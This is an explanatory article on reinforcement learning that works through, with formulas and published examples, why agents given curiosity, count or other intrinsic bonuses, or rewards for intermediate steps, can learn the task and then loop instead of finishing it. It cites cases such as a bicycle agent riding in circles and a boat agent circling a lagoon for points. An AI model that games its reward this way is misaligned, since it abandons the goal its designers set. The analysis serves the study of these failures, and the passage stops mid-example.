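# Intrinsically motivated agents that abandon their designed goal

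## What is an intrinsic reward, and when has an agent abandoned its goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. This reward represents a task, such as winning a game or reaching a place, and is called the extrinsic reward. When it is so rare that the agent may never find it by trial and error, designers often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent's own software computes from its experience. For example, the agent might get a bonus for seeing something new or for having many options open. Intrinsic rewards have let agents solve tasks on which they otherwise made no progress. But some agents learn how to do the task, then leave it undone and keep collecting the intrinsic reward.

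### A robot in a maze

A robot in a maze of square cells can move up, down, left or right at each step. It earns +1 when it reaches the exit and 0 everywhere else. Researchers call each attempt an episode, which ends when the robot reaches the exit or has taken 500 steps. They call the exit a terminal state because reaching it ends the episode.

The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick its moves. This rule is usually a neural network that turns what the robot senses into a probability for each move. Training adjusts the network so that moves that led to more reward become more likely. The training software periodically saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints of the same agent can behave quite differently in the same maze.

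Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a case just like the robot's. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the shorter route is slightly better. Discounting at this rate is equivalent to assuming a 1% chance at every step that the run will end, which gives the robot a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

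The +1 at the exit is a sparse reward, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. An untrained robot moves more or less at random. If the exit is 15 moves away by a single shortest route, the chance of taking that route on the first try is one in 4¹⁵, or about one in a billion. Wandering for 500 steps improves the odds, but not by enough in a big maze. Until the robot reaches the exit, its experience gives it no reason to prefer one move over another.

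Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, ran nearly this task in a nine-room 3-D maze from the video game Doom. The agent got a reward of +1 for finding a vest, which ended the episode, and had a limit of 2,100 steps. From a start 270 steps from the vest, a standard agent scored 0%, and the same agent with a curiosity bonus scored 100%. From 350 steps away, the standard agent still never succeeded, while the curious one got a perfect score in 66% of runs (the plots rest on three runs per method, so presumably two out of three). The researchers also tried random noise in place of the curiosity signal, and none of those agents found the vest, so it mattered what the bonus rewarded. The curious agents found the vest even though doing so cut off all further curiosity reward, which shows that an intrinsic reward does not necessarily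 draw an agent off its task.

### Putting the two rewards together

The usual recipe is a weighted sum:

r = r_ext + β r_int

The agent trains only on the sum r, in which the intrinsic coefficient β sets how much the bonus counts. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) uses this form, but other papers weight the bonus differently. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), restricts the coefficient to values between 0 and 1, while Pathak and colleagues add the two rewards without a coefficient and put a scaling factor inside the bonus. A value of β from one paper therefore means little in another.

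Even with a fixed β, the balance between the exit reward and the bonus shifts, because the exit is worth +1 on every visit while the bonus changes as the agent learns. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that the size of a prediction-error bonus can vary greatly between environments and over time. They divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary to keep it on a consistent scale.

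### The main kinds of intrinsic reward

The simplest bonus is for rarely visited places. With N(s) the number of times the robot has been in cell s,

r_int = 1/√N(s)

so the robot earns 1 for its first visit to a cell, a half for its fourth and a tenth for its hundredth. Some researchers have used 1/N instead, but *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) cites a proof that bonuses which shrink that fast cannot guarantee near-optimal learning, since the agent explores too little. Counting breaks down when the robot sees through a camera, because almost no image ever recurs exactly. The same paper's answer is a pseudo-count. A statistical model estimates how probable an image is, sees the image once more, and estimates again; the less the estimate moves, the more familiar the image must have been. If one more look raises the probability by a quarter, the pseudo-count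 is 1/(1.25 − 1) = 4, and the bonus is a half.

Curiosity bonuses reward the robot for failures of prediction. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), the method behind the Doom result, one network predicts what the robot will sense next, and the bonus is the squared error:

r_int = (η/2) ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next state, η is a scaling factor and φ is a summary of what the camera shows. The summary is the clever part. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze: no network can predict every leaf, so an agent rewarded for errors in raw pixels would find them endlessly rewarding. They therefore train φ on a side task, which is to work out from two successive images which action the agent took. Leaves are no help with that, so φ has little reason to represent them. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) the same idea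 appears in terms of probability, as a reward of −log p for the next observation, with squared error as a special case.

Random Network Distillation (RND) keeps the prediction error and changes what there is to predict. A network f with random weights, which never change, turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network g learns to reproduce those numbers on the observations that the agent has met:

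r_int = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖²

The robot earns a larger bonus where g has had little training. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model too limited to represent it, and training that fails to find a good fit. Only the lack of data signals novelty. RND removes randomness and model limits as causes, because f is deterministic and g can in principle copy it. Trained on this bonus alone, their agent found more than half the rooms in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It also scored points, since a key opens a door to a new room, but its score did not stay high because interactions stopped earning a bonus once they became repetitive. One weakness is that the bonus can't be read as a number of visits. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that how fast the bonus shrinks depends on the details of training.

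Entropy bonuses reward variety, either in what the robot does or in where it goes. For actions the formula is

H(A | s) = −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Four equally likely moves give 2 bits, and a robot that always turns left has 0. State entropy is the same sum over cells, with the share of time spent in each cell as the probability: a robot that divides its time evenly among 64 cells has 6 bits, and one that shuttles between two cells has 1. The two can come apart. A robot that picks every move at random has the highest possible action entropy and may still spend its life jittering near the start.

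Empowerment measures how much the robot's choices matter:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The term I(A; S′ | s) is the mutual information between the action and the next state, which is the number of bits the next state reveals about the action. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the action. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calculates that the value is 2 bits for an open cell with four free neighbours. By the same calculation, a dead end has 1 bit, because every move either takes the robot back out or leaves it where it is.

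Homeostatic rewards come from biology. The agent has an internal need, such as battery charge h, with a set point k, and it earns reward for getting closer to the set point:

r_int = |h_before − k| − |h_after − k|

With k at 80%, charging from 50% to 60% gives a reward of 10, and charging from 80% to 90% gives a reward of -10. Such rewards typically penalize overshooting, as the analysis in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) shows. This distinguishes them from curiosity, where more is always better.

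### Where the idea came from

The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology, where it first meant behaviour "for its own sake", without any apparent purpose. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) traces that definition to Daniel Berlyne in 1966. Belikov credits the first formal computational methods to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 described how to build curiosity and boredom into neural controllers. In his proposal, unlike in much of the later work, the agent earns reward only for things that are hard to predict but learnable, so watching white noise on a television, his own later example, should soon stop being rewarding. This requires a measure of learning progress. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to measure it, and a year later Burda and colleagues called the existing ways computationally demanding and hard to scale. ICM and RND are compromises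 that reward the raw prediction error but try to choose what is predicted so that the error comes mostly from novelty.

The phrase "intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning" goes back to a 2004 conference paper by Singh, Barto and Chentanez, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They built a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, music buttons and a toy monkey. The agent earned intrinsic reward for unexpected changes in light or sound, in proportion to its prediction error. It switched the light on repeatedly until it could predict the result and the reward ran out, then moved on to something harder. The extrinsic reward came only when the monkey cried out, which took a sequence of 14 actions. Over 100 repetitions, the agent with intrinsic rewards learned to do this much faster on average than the agent without them.

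That comparison seems to have changed two things at once, since the intrinsically rewarded agent also built up a store of reusable skills. Barto and Şimşek soon separated the two effects in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* and found that the skills accounted for nearly all of the gain. Adding the intrinsic reward helped only slightly, and the more weight it had, the worse the agent did at the task. A second design, which rewarded improvement in the skills themselves, helped early in training but distracted the agent later. Barto and Şimşek concluded that an intrinsic reward in effect redefines the problem, and that an agent may pursue it at the expense of the goal its designers set. They did not consider this a strong objection to intrinsic reward. They define extrinsic reward as specific to one problem and intrinsic reward as useful across many, so they argue that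 judging intrinsic reward by a single task misses most of its value. That is a fair point about an agent that will face many tasks, but it is less reassuring to someone who built a robot for one task, such as leaving a maze.

### When has an agent abandoned its goal?

An agent has abandoned its goal when three things are true together:

- it is able to reach the goal;
- it does not reach it;
- the intrinsic reward explains why.

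A robot can be considered able to reach the exit if an earlier checkpoint did so reliably, from the same starting cells and within the same time limit. One lucky arrival in ten thousand episodes is not enough. Failure also needs a deadline, because the success rate ignores delay. A robot that explores the maze and exits at step 480 has a success rate of 100%, but its extrinsic return, discounted at the γ = 0.99 used in training, is only 0.008, compared with 0.86 for the direct route.

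The explanation is the hardest part to establish. The best test is to lower β, train the robot a little longer, and see whether it goes back to using the exit. Switching off the bonus without further training proves nothing, because the network can keep repeating the choices that the bonus made likely even when it no longer receives the bonus. Barto and Şimşek saw something similar in the playroom, where their agent went on valuing certain actions highly long after the intrinsic reward for them had gone.

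An intrinsic reward can explain why an agent abandoned its goal even when doing so didn't earn the most reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received a homeostatic reward with a provable cap and could reset their needs with an easy action. They learned to use the reset and gave up the task. The follow-up paper, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), emphasizes that solving the task was still the best policy under the same reward. The intrinsic reward still explains the agents' behavior through what they happened to learn.

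Four robots, all failing to leave the maze, show what the definition lets in and keeps out.

An agent that has never found the exit and has no prospect of finding it is incapable of reaching its goal. This happened to the curiosity-driven agent that Pathak and colleagues set to play *Super Mario Bros.*, which got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through the first level. Crossing the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that always falls in gets no signal that there is anything on the other side. To an observer, it might look uninterested in going further.

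Another robot is early in its training and still wanders from cell to cell. It also earns intrinsic reward and misses the exit, but it has not yet learned the way, and the bonus is meant to make it wander. The designer has to wait to tell this robot from one that will never stop wandering. With a count bonus, the designer can at least calculate when exploration should be fading, because the bonus for a cell falls to 0.01 after 10,000 visits, but RND has no such schedule.

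A different robot used to leave by the exit in 15 steps, as an old checkpoint confirms. Now it comes up to the exit, turns round and circles the corridors until time runs out, and when its designers cut β and resume training it starts leaving again. This robot has abandoned its goal. (Whether circling really earns it more depends on the size of the bonus, the discount factor and what the robot forgoes when the episode ends.)

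The last robot heads for the wrong place after someone has changed the maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. An added bonus didn't cause this failure. The mouse was rewarded for reaching the cheese, but in training that always meant going to the corner. The remedy is also different. In a companion experiment, where a coin normally lay at the end of a level, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The robot that circles past its exit goes wrong even in the maze it trained in.

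Abandonment overlaps with reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A robot that loops through the corridors for its novelty bonus is doing both. But many cases of reward hacking exploit a flaw in the extrinsic reward and involve no intrinsic reward. An agent that trains on curiosity alone has no designed goal, so it cannot abandon one.

Real results are often harder to sort than the four robots. Pathak and colleagues also tested a cruder curious agent, whose bonus came from errors in predicting raw pixels. It solved the 270-step Doom maze, but did much worse when they covered 40% of its view with white noise. The unpredictable noise may have kept the agent from a vest it knew how to find. More likely, the noise raised the bonus so much everywhere that the bonus no longer favored any particular place, and the agent never learned the way. The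 low score fits both explanations, so distinguishing them would require testing whether any checkpoint of that agent could reach the vest with the noise on.

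## When does an agent earn more by carrying on than by finishing?

When the maze robot reaches the exit, it earns +1 and the episode ends, so it gives up every bonus it could have collected afterwards. If those bonuses are worth more than the exit reward, the robot maximizes its return by staying in the maze, even if it knows the way out. The bonus size at which this happens is often small, and a short calculation gives it.

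### The break-even bonus

Suppose that the exit pays R and that the robot earns the same net bonus b for every step it spends in the maze. Here b already includes the intrinsic coefficient β, and "net" means after subtracting any cost of taking a step. A robot that exits at step T first collects T bonuses, so its return is

finish at step T: b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + γ^T R

The first term is the sum b + γb + γ²b + … over T steps, and the second is the exit reward, discounted for the delay. A robot that never exits collects b forever:

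carry on: b/(1 − γ)

Subtracting the first return from the second leaves

γ^T [b/(1 − γ) − R]

Since γ^T is positive, only the bracket decides which return is larger. Carrying on earns more when

b > (1 − γ)R

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the break-even bonus is 0.01 per step, or 1% of the reward for the whole task. For a robot 15 steps from the exit, if the bonus is 0.02, leaving by the shortest route is worth 1.14 and circling forever is worth 2. If the bonus is 0.005, leaving is worth 0.93 and circling is worth 0.5.

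The condition doesn't depend on the distance T, because both robots earn the same bonuses until step T. Moving the exit closer therefore doesn't make a well-trained robot more likely to use it. Distance only affects the size of the difference between the two returns. From 300 steps away, that difference is about a twentieth of what it is at the door.

The same result follows from comparing what the robot gains and loses by delaying its exit one step. It gains b, but its exit reward shrinks from R to γR, a loss of (1 − γ)R. If b is larger than this loss, every further delay also increases its total discounted reward, whereas if b is smaller, the robot does best to take the shortest route. A constant bonus therefore never makes it worthwhile to delay for a while and then leave.

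Training may not find the policy that earns the most reward. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* gave up their task even though solving it still earned more reward.

### Imitation learners that loop

The closest published calculations come from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. In one common method, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent receives a reward of −log(1 − D). Like a curiosity bonus, this reward is added at every step and is never negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that it therefore acts as a bonus for staying in the episode. An agent can collect more reward by moving in loops near the expert's path than by completing the task.

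Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two positions and a goal. The expert moves from the first position to the second, and then to the goal. An imitator could step back to the first position once before finishing. With γ = 0.99, this detour lowers the total reward only if the reward for the expert's first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last. They calculate that the discriminator would give 0.3 for the first move and 0.477 for the last, a ratio of 63%, so the imitator earns more by taking the detour.

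Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider an endless loop. Their idealized discriminator gives a reward of R for each move the expert would make and nothing for other moves. The agent follows the expert until one move before the end, then alternates between wrong moves and right ones. This earns more than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618, as it almost always is in practice. The length of the path again cancels out. The threshold is this low because an ordinary expert move earns as much as the final one. In their experiments with small grid worlds, agents with an always-positive reward tended to leave the task unfinished.

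Kostrikov and colleagues trace the problem to a convention in reinforcement learning software, which in effect treats a finished episode as a state that the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of 0 at every step. Whether the agent does better by finishing depends on whether it would earn more or less than 0 by continuing. Both teams then designed corrected rewards.

A bonus for carrying on does no harm when carrying on is part of the task. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues note that +1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in the Atari game *Breakout*, where a player who keeps the ball in play also breaks more bricks. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves a stronger result for a memory task in which the agent has to reproduce a sequence and its first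 mistake ends the episode. Adding a bonus with any weight leaves the best policies unchanged, provided that the bonus is never negative and depends only on what the agent has observed so far. This is because each correct answer earns the agent at least as much bonus as ending the episode there would. The maze robot's episode, by contrast, ends when it succeeds.

### Step penalties

Designers often subtract a small penalty c at each step so that the agent hurries. This raises the break-even bonus to (1 − γ)R + c, because the bonus must also offset the penalty. With a penalty of 0.005, the robot earns more by staying only if the bonus exceeds 0.015.

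If the penalty is larger than the bonus, b is negative and the robot earns most by ending the episode soon. In Jena and colleagues' simpler grid worlds, where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, a constant negative reward was enough for agents to learn to reach it without demonstrations.

A step penalty large enough to stop the robot from staying in the maze forever can make it leave by the wrong route if there is another way to end the episode. Suppose that the exit is 15 steps away, but a pit one step away also ends the episode and gives no reward. At a net reward of −0.1 per step, walking to the exit is worth 0.86 − 1.40 = −0.54, which is less than the −0.1 for jumping into the pit. Jena and colleagues tested similar worlds, in which touching lava or opening the wrong door also ended the episode, and found that agents with always-negative rewards settled on poor policies.

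### Discounting

Designers have a good reason to raise the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999, because the robot then values a reward 300 steps away, such as a distant exit, at 74% of its full value instead of 5%. But the change also raises the value of an endless stream of bonuses of size b from 100b to 1,000b, which cuts the break-even bonus from 0.01 to 0.001.

Discounting the two rewards separately avoids some of this. For RND, Burda and colleagues used 0.999 for the game's reward and 0.99 for the bonus. Their agent did much better at *Montezuma's Revenge* than with 0.99 for both, while raising both to 0.999 made it worse. (These are noisy results: when they ran the best setting again with ten other random seeds, the scores differed considerably.)

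If bonuses stop when the episode ends, using separate discount factors for bonuses and task reward makes the break-even bonus depend on the distance to the exit. With Burda and colleagues' two discount factors, it is about 0.15 for a robot 300 steps away and 0.01 for a robot at the door. With a bonus of 0.05, leaving therefore looks better from 300 steps away, but circling looks better once the robot reaches the door.

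### Time limits

If the episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the robot can't collect bonuses forever. Suppose that the limit is 200 steps and the robot can reach the exit at step 20. By leaving then, it gives up 180 steps of bonuses, and staying until time runs out earns more when

b > (1 − γ)R/(1 − γ^180)

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold rises from 0.01 to about 0.012. The rise is small because the discount factor already made anything more than a few hundred steps away nearly worthless. A time limit matters much more when γ is close to 1:

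| Discount factor γ | Break-even bonus, no time limit | Break-even bonus, limit of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0061 |
| 1 (no discounting) | any positive bonus | 0.0056 |

Besides leaving at once or never leaving, the robot could wait near the exit, collect bonuses, and leave on the last step, which would still give a success rate of 100%. With a bonus of 0.02 and γ = 0.99, leaving at step 20 is worth 1.18, never leaving 1.73, and leaving on the last step 1.86.

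To time its exit, the robot needs to know how many steps are left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a small problem. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump once for +1 into a trap that gives −1 at every later step, so it should jump just before time runs out. It can learn to do this if it sees the remaining time, but otherwise it does best never to jump. A maze robot without a clock can likewise leave at once, leave at some random moment, or stay until the end.

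The effect of a time limit also depends on its purpose. Some tasks have a real deadline, but in others the designers cut training into short episodes only to vary the agent's experience, and want a policy that would work indefinitely. For the second kind of task, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the final state when time runs out, as if the episode had continued. With this method, a simulated one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. But if the maze robot trains this way, it also counts the bonuses it would earn after the limit, so its threshold returns to 0.01 and the limit gives no protection.

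### Bonuses that never run out

So far b has been constant, which is realistic for some bonuses. A bonus for moving depends on what the robot does, and not on what it has already learned, so the thousandth lap of a corridor pays as much as the first. The same is true of bonuses for staying alive, for varying one's actions, or for having many options open. (A bonus attached to a subgoal, such as picking up a key, behaves like this too if the agent can collect it repeatedly.)

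*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case with numbers close to those of the maze. A language model wrote reward functions for agents in a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One function gave a reward of +0.02 for every step forward, and γ was 0.99. The agent walked in circles and solved the task in only about 5% of episodes. Turning earned no bonus, but an agent that spent a third of its steps turning would still average 0.013 per step, above the break-even bonus for a goal reward of 1.

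The arithmetic fits, but this agent may never have been able to reach the goal reliably. Agents with no added reward solved the same task only 2.3% of the time, so circling may have kept this one from learning the way in the first place. A smaller version of the task is a fairer test, because agents with no added reward solved it 99.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues tried an RND bonus there with three coefficients, each over ten runs. At the end of training, agents solved every episode with a coefficient of 0.01, 15% with 0.1, and 4.5% with 0.5. The larger coefficients severely hurt performance on an easy task, but these figures don't show whether the agents first learned the task and then abandoned it.

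Keeping a constant bonus sometimes works better than removing it. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes simulated walking robots trained with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each step on which they had not fallen over. When the robots were scored without the bonus, those trained with a bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus, even a basic gait was too hard to learn. With a bonus of 5, the training algorithm exploited the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward.

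Some curiosity bonuses also never run out. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the machine's display goes dark, or keep the display on. The display shows random digits and colors according to a rule the agent already knows, so the agent has nothing to learn from it. A reward for surprising observations still favors the display at every discount factor below 1, because the agent can't predict the next color any better after a million steps than after one. Empowerment also favors the display, because the agent's buttons keep affecting the digits. These are proofs about the best policies in a setting with no designed goal, but they show that randomness can supply a constant b,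 which is all the break-even condition requires.

### Bonuses that fade

A count bonus does shrink, so it can outbid the exit early in training and lose to it later. Suppose that the robot earns β/√N for entering a cell it has visited N times, and that it visits M cells evenly. After t steps it has visited each cell about t/M times, so its bonus per step is β√(M/t). This falls below the break-even bonus after about

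t = M (β/((1 − γ)R))²

steps. With M = 100 cells, β = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and R = 1, that is 10,000 steps, by which time the robot has entered each cell 100 times and earns 0.1/√100 = 0.01 per step.

This estimate assumes that the bonus stays at its current level. The bonus keeps falling, so staying forever is worth a little less than the formula gives. The error is small here because the bonus falls by only about 0.5% over the next 100 steps, which is roughly the horizon set by the discount factor. Uneven visits could matter more, because a robot that has rarely visited some corridors can still earn larger bonuses there.

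Ten thousand steps is 50 episodes of 200 steps. A robot that discovered the exit early might therefore circle for dozens of episodes and then begin to leave again with no change to its reward formula, so abandonment can be temporary. Its duration is proportional to β²/(1 − γ)². Doubling β makes it last four times as long, and raising γ to 0.999 makes it last a hundred times as long, or a million steps. A training run could easily end before the robot begins to leave again.

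Without discounting or a time limit, the phase would never end. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … grows without bound, roughly as twice the square root of the number of terms, so it eventually exceeds any exit reward. Viteri and colleagues find that a nearly identical bonus has an infinite total even though its long-run average per step is zero.

The design of the count is one of several things that can keep a bonus from fading on this schedule. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) tests a bonus whose counts reset to zero in every episode. In the maze with 100 cells and 200 steps, a robot that spread its visits evenly would enter each cell only twice before the reset. Its bonus would never fall below about 0.07, seven times the break-even level, however long it had trained.

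Noise can also keep a bonus from fading. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove that bonuses for information gain, which measure how much an observation teaches the agent about its environment, shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain. They note that prediction-error bonuses have no such guarantee in noisy environments, and that a persistent bonus can bias the final policy away from the best one for the task. The rescaling that Burda and colleagues apply to RND may also slow the fading, because it divides the bonus by a running estimate, and if that estimate shrinks too, the bonus shrinks less.

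A bonus can keep influencing an agent after the bonus is gone, as Barto and Şimşek's playroom agent showed. Many algorithms store an estimate of the return for each action in each state, and those estimates include bonuses from earlier in training. In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos (2020) argue that this makes agents explore for too long and can leave them oscillating between neighboring states. In one experiment, an agent learned to walk along a cliff to a goal with a bonus added to its reward. When Morere and Ramos set the bonus to zero after 30 episodes and stopped updating the agent's model, its returns dropped sharply. Their bonus was a penalty for repeating an action in the same state, so the agent wasn't pursuing a positive reward. But the maze robot could likewise keep circling for a while after circling stops bringing a reward.

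### When the bonus continues into the next episode

The break-even condition assumes that reaching the exit cuts off the bonus. It doesn't have to. Training software usually puts the robot back at the start and begins another episode, in which the robot can earn more bonuses. If the intrinsic return counts these too, finishing at step T is worth

b/(1 − γ) + γ^T R

when the bonus is the same in the new episode. This is more than b/(1 − γ) for any positive R, so the robot should always finish, however large the bonus is.

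The robot still loses some bonuses if it restarts in a familiar place. Suppose it earns no bonus for its first 15 steps after a restart, because it knows that part of the maze too well, and then earns b as before. By leaving through the exit, it gives up 15 steps of bonuses instead of all future ones. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, staying earns more only if b is above about 0.07, seven times the usual threshold. The longer the robot takes to get back to somewhere interesting, the closer the threshold gets to 0.01.

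Burda and colleagues chose this arrangement for RND with death in mind, not exits. They describe a player attempting a dangerous maneuver to reach what might be a secret room. If her return stops at "game over", failing means losing everything she could have discovered afterwards, so she becomes too cautious. In fact, she loses only the time it takes to replay the dull early part of the game.

The RND agent treats the game's own reward as episodic, because counting it across episodes would create a different exploit. An agent could collect a reward near the start, deliberately lose the game, and repeat this. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 every ten steps is worth about 10 in total, which could easily exceed what the agent would earn by playing on. The intrinsic return does continue across episodes, so the RND agent estimates the two returns separately and adds the estimates.

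When Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents whose returns continued past game over found more rooms than those whose returns stopped there. With the game's reward added, agents with continuing returns still found more rooms but scored about the same on average. Neither comparison tests the maze robot's problem, because episodes of this game normally end in failure. The argument that continuing returns can get an agent to finish its task therefore depends on the arithmetic and on how accurately the agent estimates what it will earn after a restart.

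## Why does rewarding a step towards the goal keep an agent from reaching it?

A bonus can be worth more than the goal even if the robot doesn't get it at every step. Suppose the maze robot's designers add a reward of 0.1 for entering a certain corridor, because the route to the exit runs through it. The robot can step in and out of the corridor repeatedly and collect 0.1 every two steps. That averages 0.05 per step, five times the break-even bonus at γ = 0.99, so the robot gets more reward by doing this forever than by leaving the maze.

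### Loops that pay

A loop is a series of moves that brings the agent back to where it began. If a loop takes k steps and its rewards, discounted to the start of the loop, add up to C, then repeating it forever is worth

C/(1 − γ^k)

This is about 5 for the corridor, compared with at most 1 for the exit. Without discounting or a time limit, repeating any loop whose rewards add up to a positive number eventually earns more than reaching any goal.

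Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example. An agent moves along a row of four positions, with a goal just past the right-hand end. Each move between positions earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move to the right between positions. Moving right now earns 2 and moving left still earns −1, so going right and then left earns 1. Going straight to the goal from the left-hand end earns 106. Klassen uses no discounting, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than that.

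Discounting can make finishing the better choice for this agent if γ is low enough. With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 103 and shuttling forever is worth 51. With γ = 0.999, finishing is worth 106 and shuttling 501. The break-even condition gives the same answer, because the loop earns about 0.5 per step, which is below the threshold (1 − γ)R of 1 in the first case and above the threshold of 0.1 in the second.

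The loop also yields no net added reward if the designer subtracts 3 for every move to the left. The added reward is then potential-based: it equals the change in a score assigned to each position. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of added rewards to the lack of this property.

### The bicycle and the boat

The best-known rewarded loop comes from a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to learn to balance and then to ride to a goal. Balancing alone was hard to learn. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article, describes an agent that sensed the bicycle's tilt and handlebar angle, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback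 was a punishment for falling over. It fell about 500 times, on average, before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. Later authors often write that it circled the goal, but the original passage, which Klassen quotes, describes circles around the starting point.

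A rough calculation shows why riding in circles was rewarded. Suppose the rider earns 1 for every meter it gets closer to a goal one kilometer away. On a circle with a radius of 30 meters, the rider gets about 60 meters closer during half of each lap and 60 meters further away during the other half, so each lap earns about 60. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 plus any reward for reaching it, while 17 laps earn about 1,020. If the rider also lost 1 for every meter it moved away from the goal, each lap would earn nothing.

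Riding straight out and straight back would have exploited such a reward better than circling. It would earn half a point per meter, if the bicycle could turn on the spot, while a lap of that 188-meter circle earns about a third of a point per meter. Training evidently led the agent to a loop that earned enough reward. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get an agent to ride to the goal, so their method could solve the task.

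In the racing game CoastRunners, players steer a boat and earn points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its circles so that it hit them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

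The agent could keep earning rewards in the lagoon because the targets reappeared. If each target had given a reward only once, a second lap would have earned nothing, and the agent would have had to move along the course to earn more.

OpenAI's researchers used the score that came with the game and assumed that it reflected the goal of finishing the race. They had no separate reward for finishing to compare it with. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, but that isn't quite accurate, because a shaping reward is an extra reward that designers add to guide learning.

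People wrote both reward rules by hand, basing one on the bicycle's position and the other on hits in a game, so neither reward was intrinsic. These agents were therefore reward hacking, but they had not abandoned a goal in the sense used for the maze robots.

These examples are relevant because the agent faces the same choice between collecting a reward and pursuing the goal. Designers reward moving closer, hitting targets or seeing new places because these usually accompany success, but the agent collects the reward whether or not it succeeds. The boat's reward was worse in one respect, because it did not shrink with repetition as a novelty bonus usually does.

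### How small a reward for the means is enough?

It is tempting to think that a small reward for a useful step does only small harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this can be badly wrong. They call something that people want for its own sake a terminal goal, and something that they want only because it leads there an instrumental goal. (A terminal goal in this sense need not end the episode, and in their example nothing ever ends.)

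The example has three states and two actions:

| State | True reward | If the agent chooses "move" | If the agent chooses "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Goes to the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Goes to the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

M is large and ε is small, so the terminal goal pays well but the agent can't get back to it quickly. Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting. The best policy is always to move, which earns an average of

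r* = ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

The worst is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 at every step.

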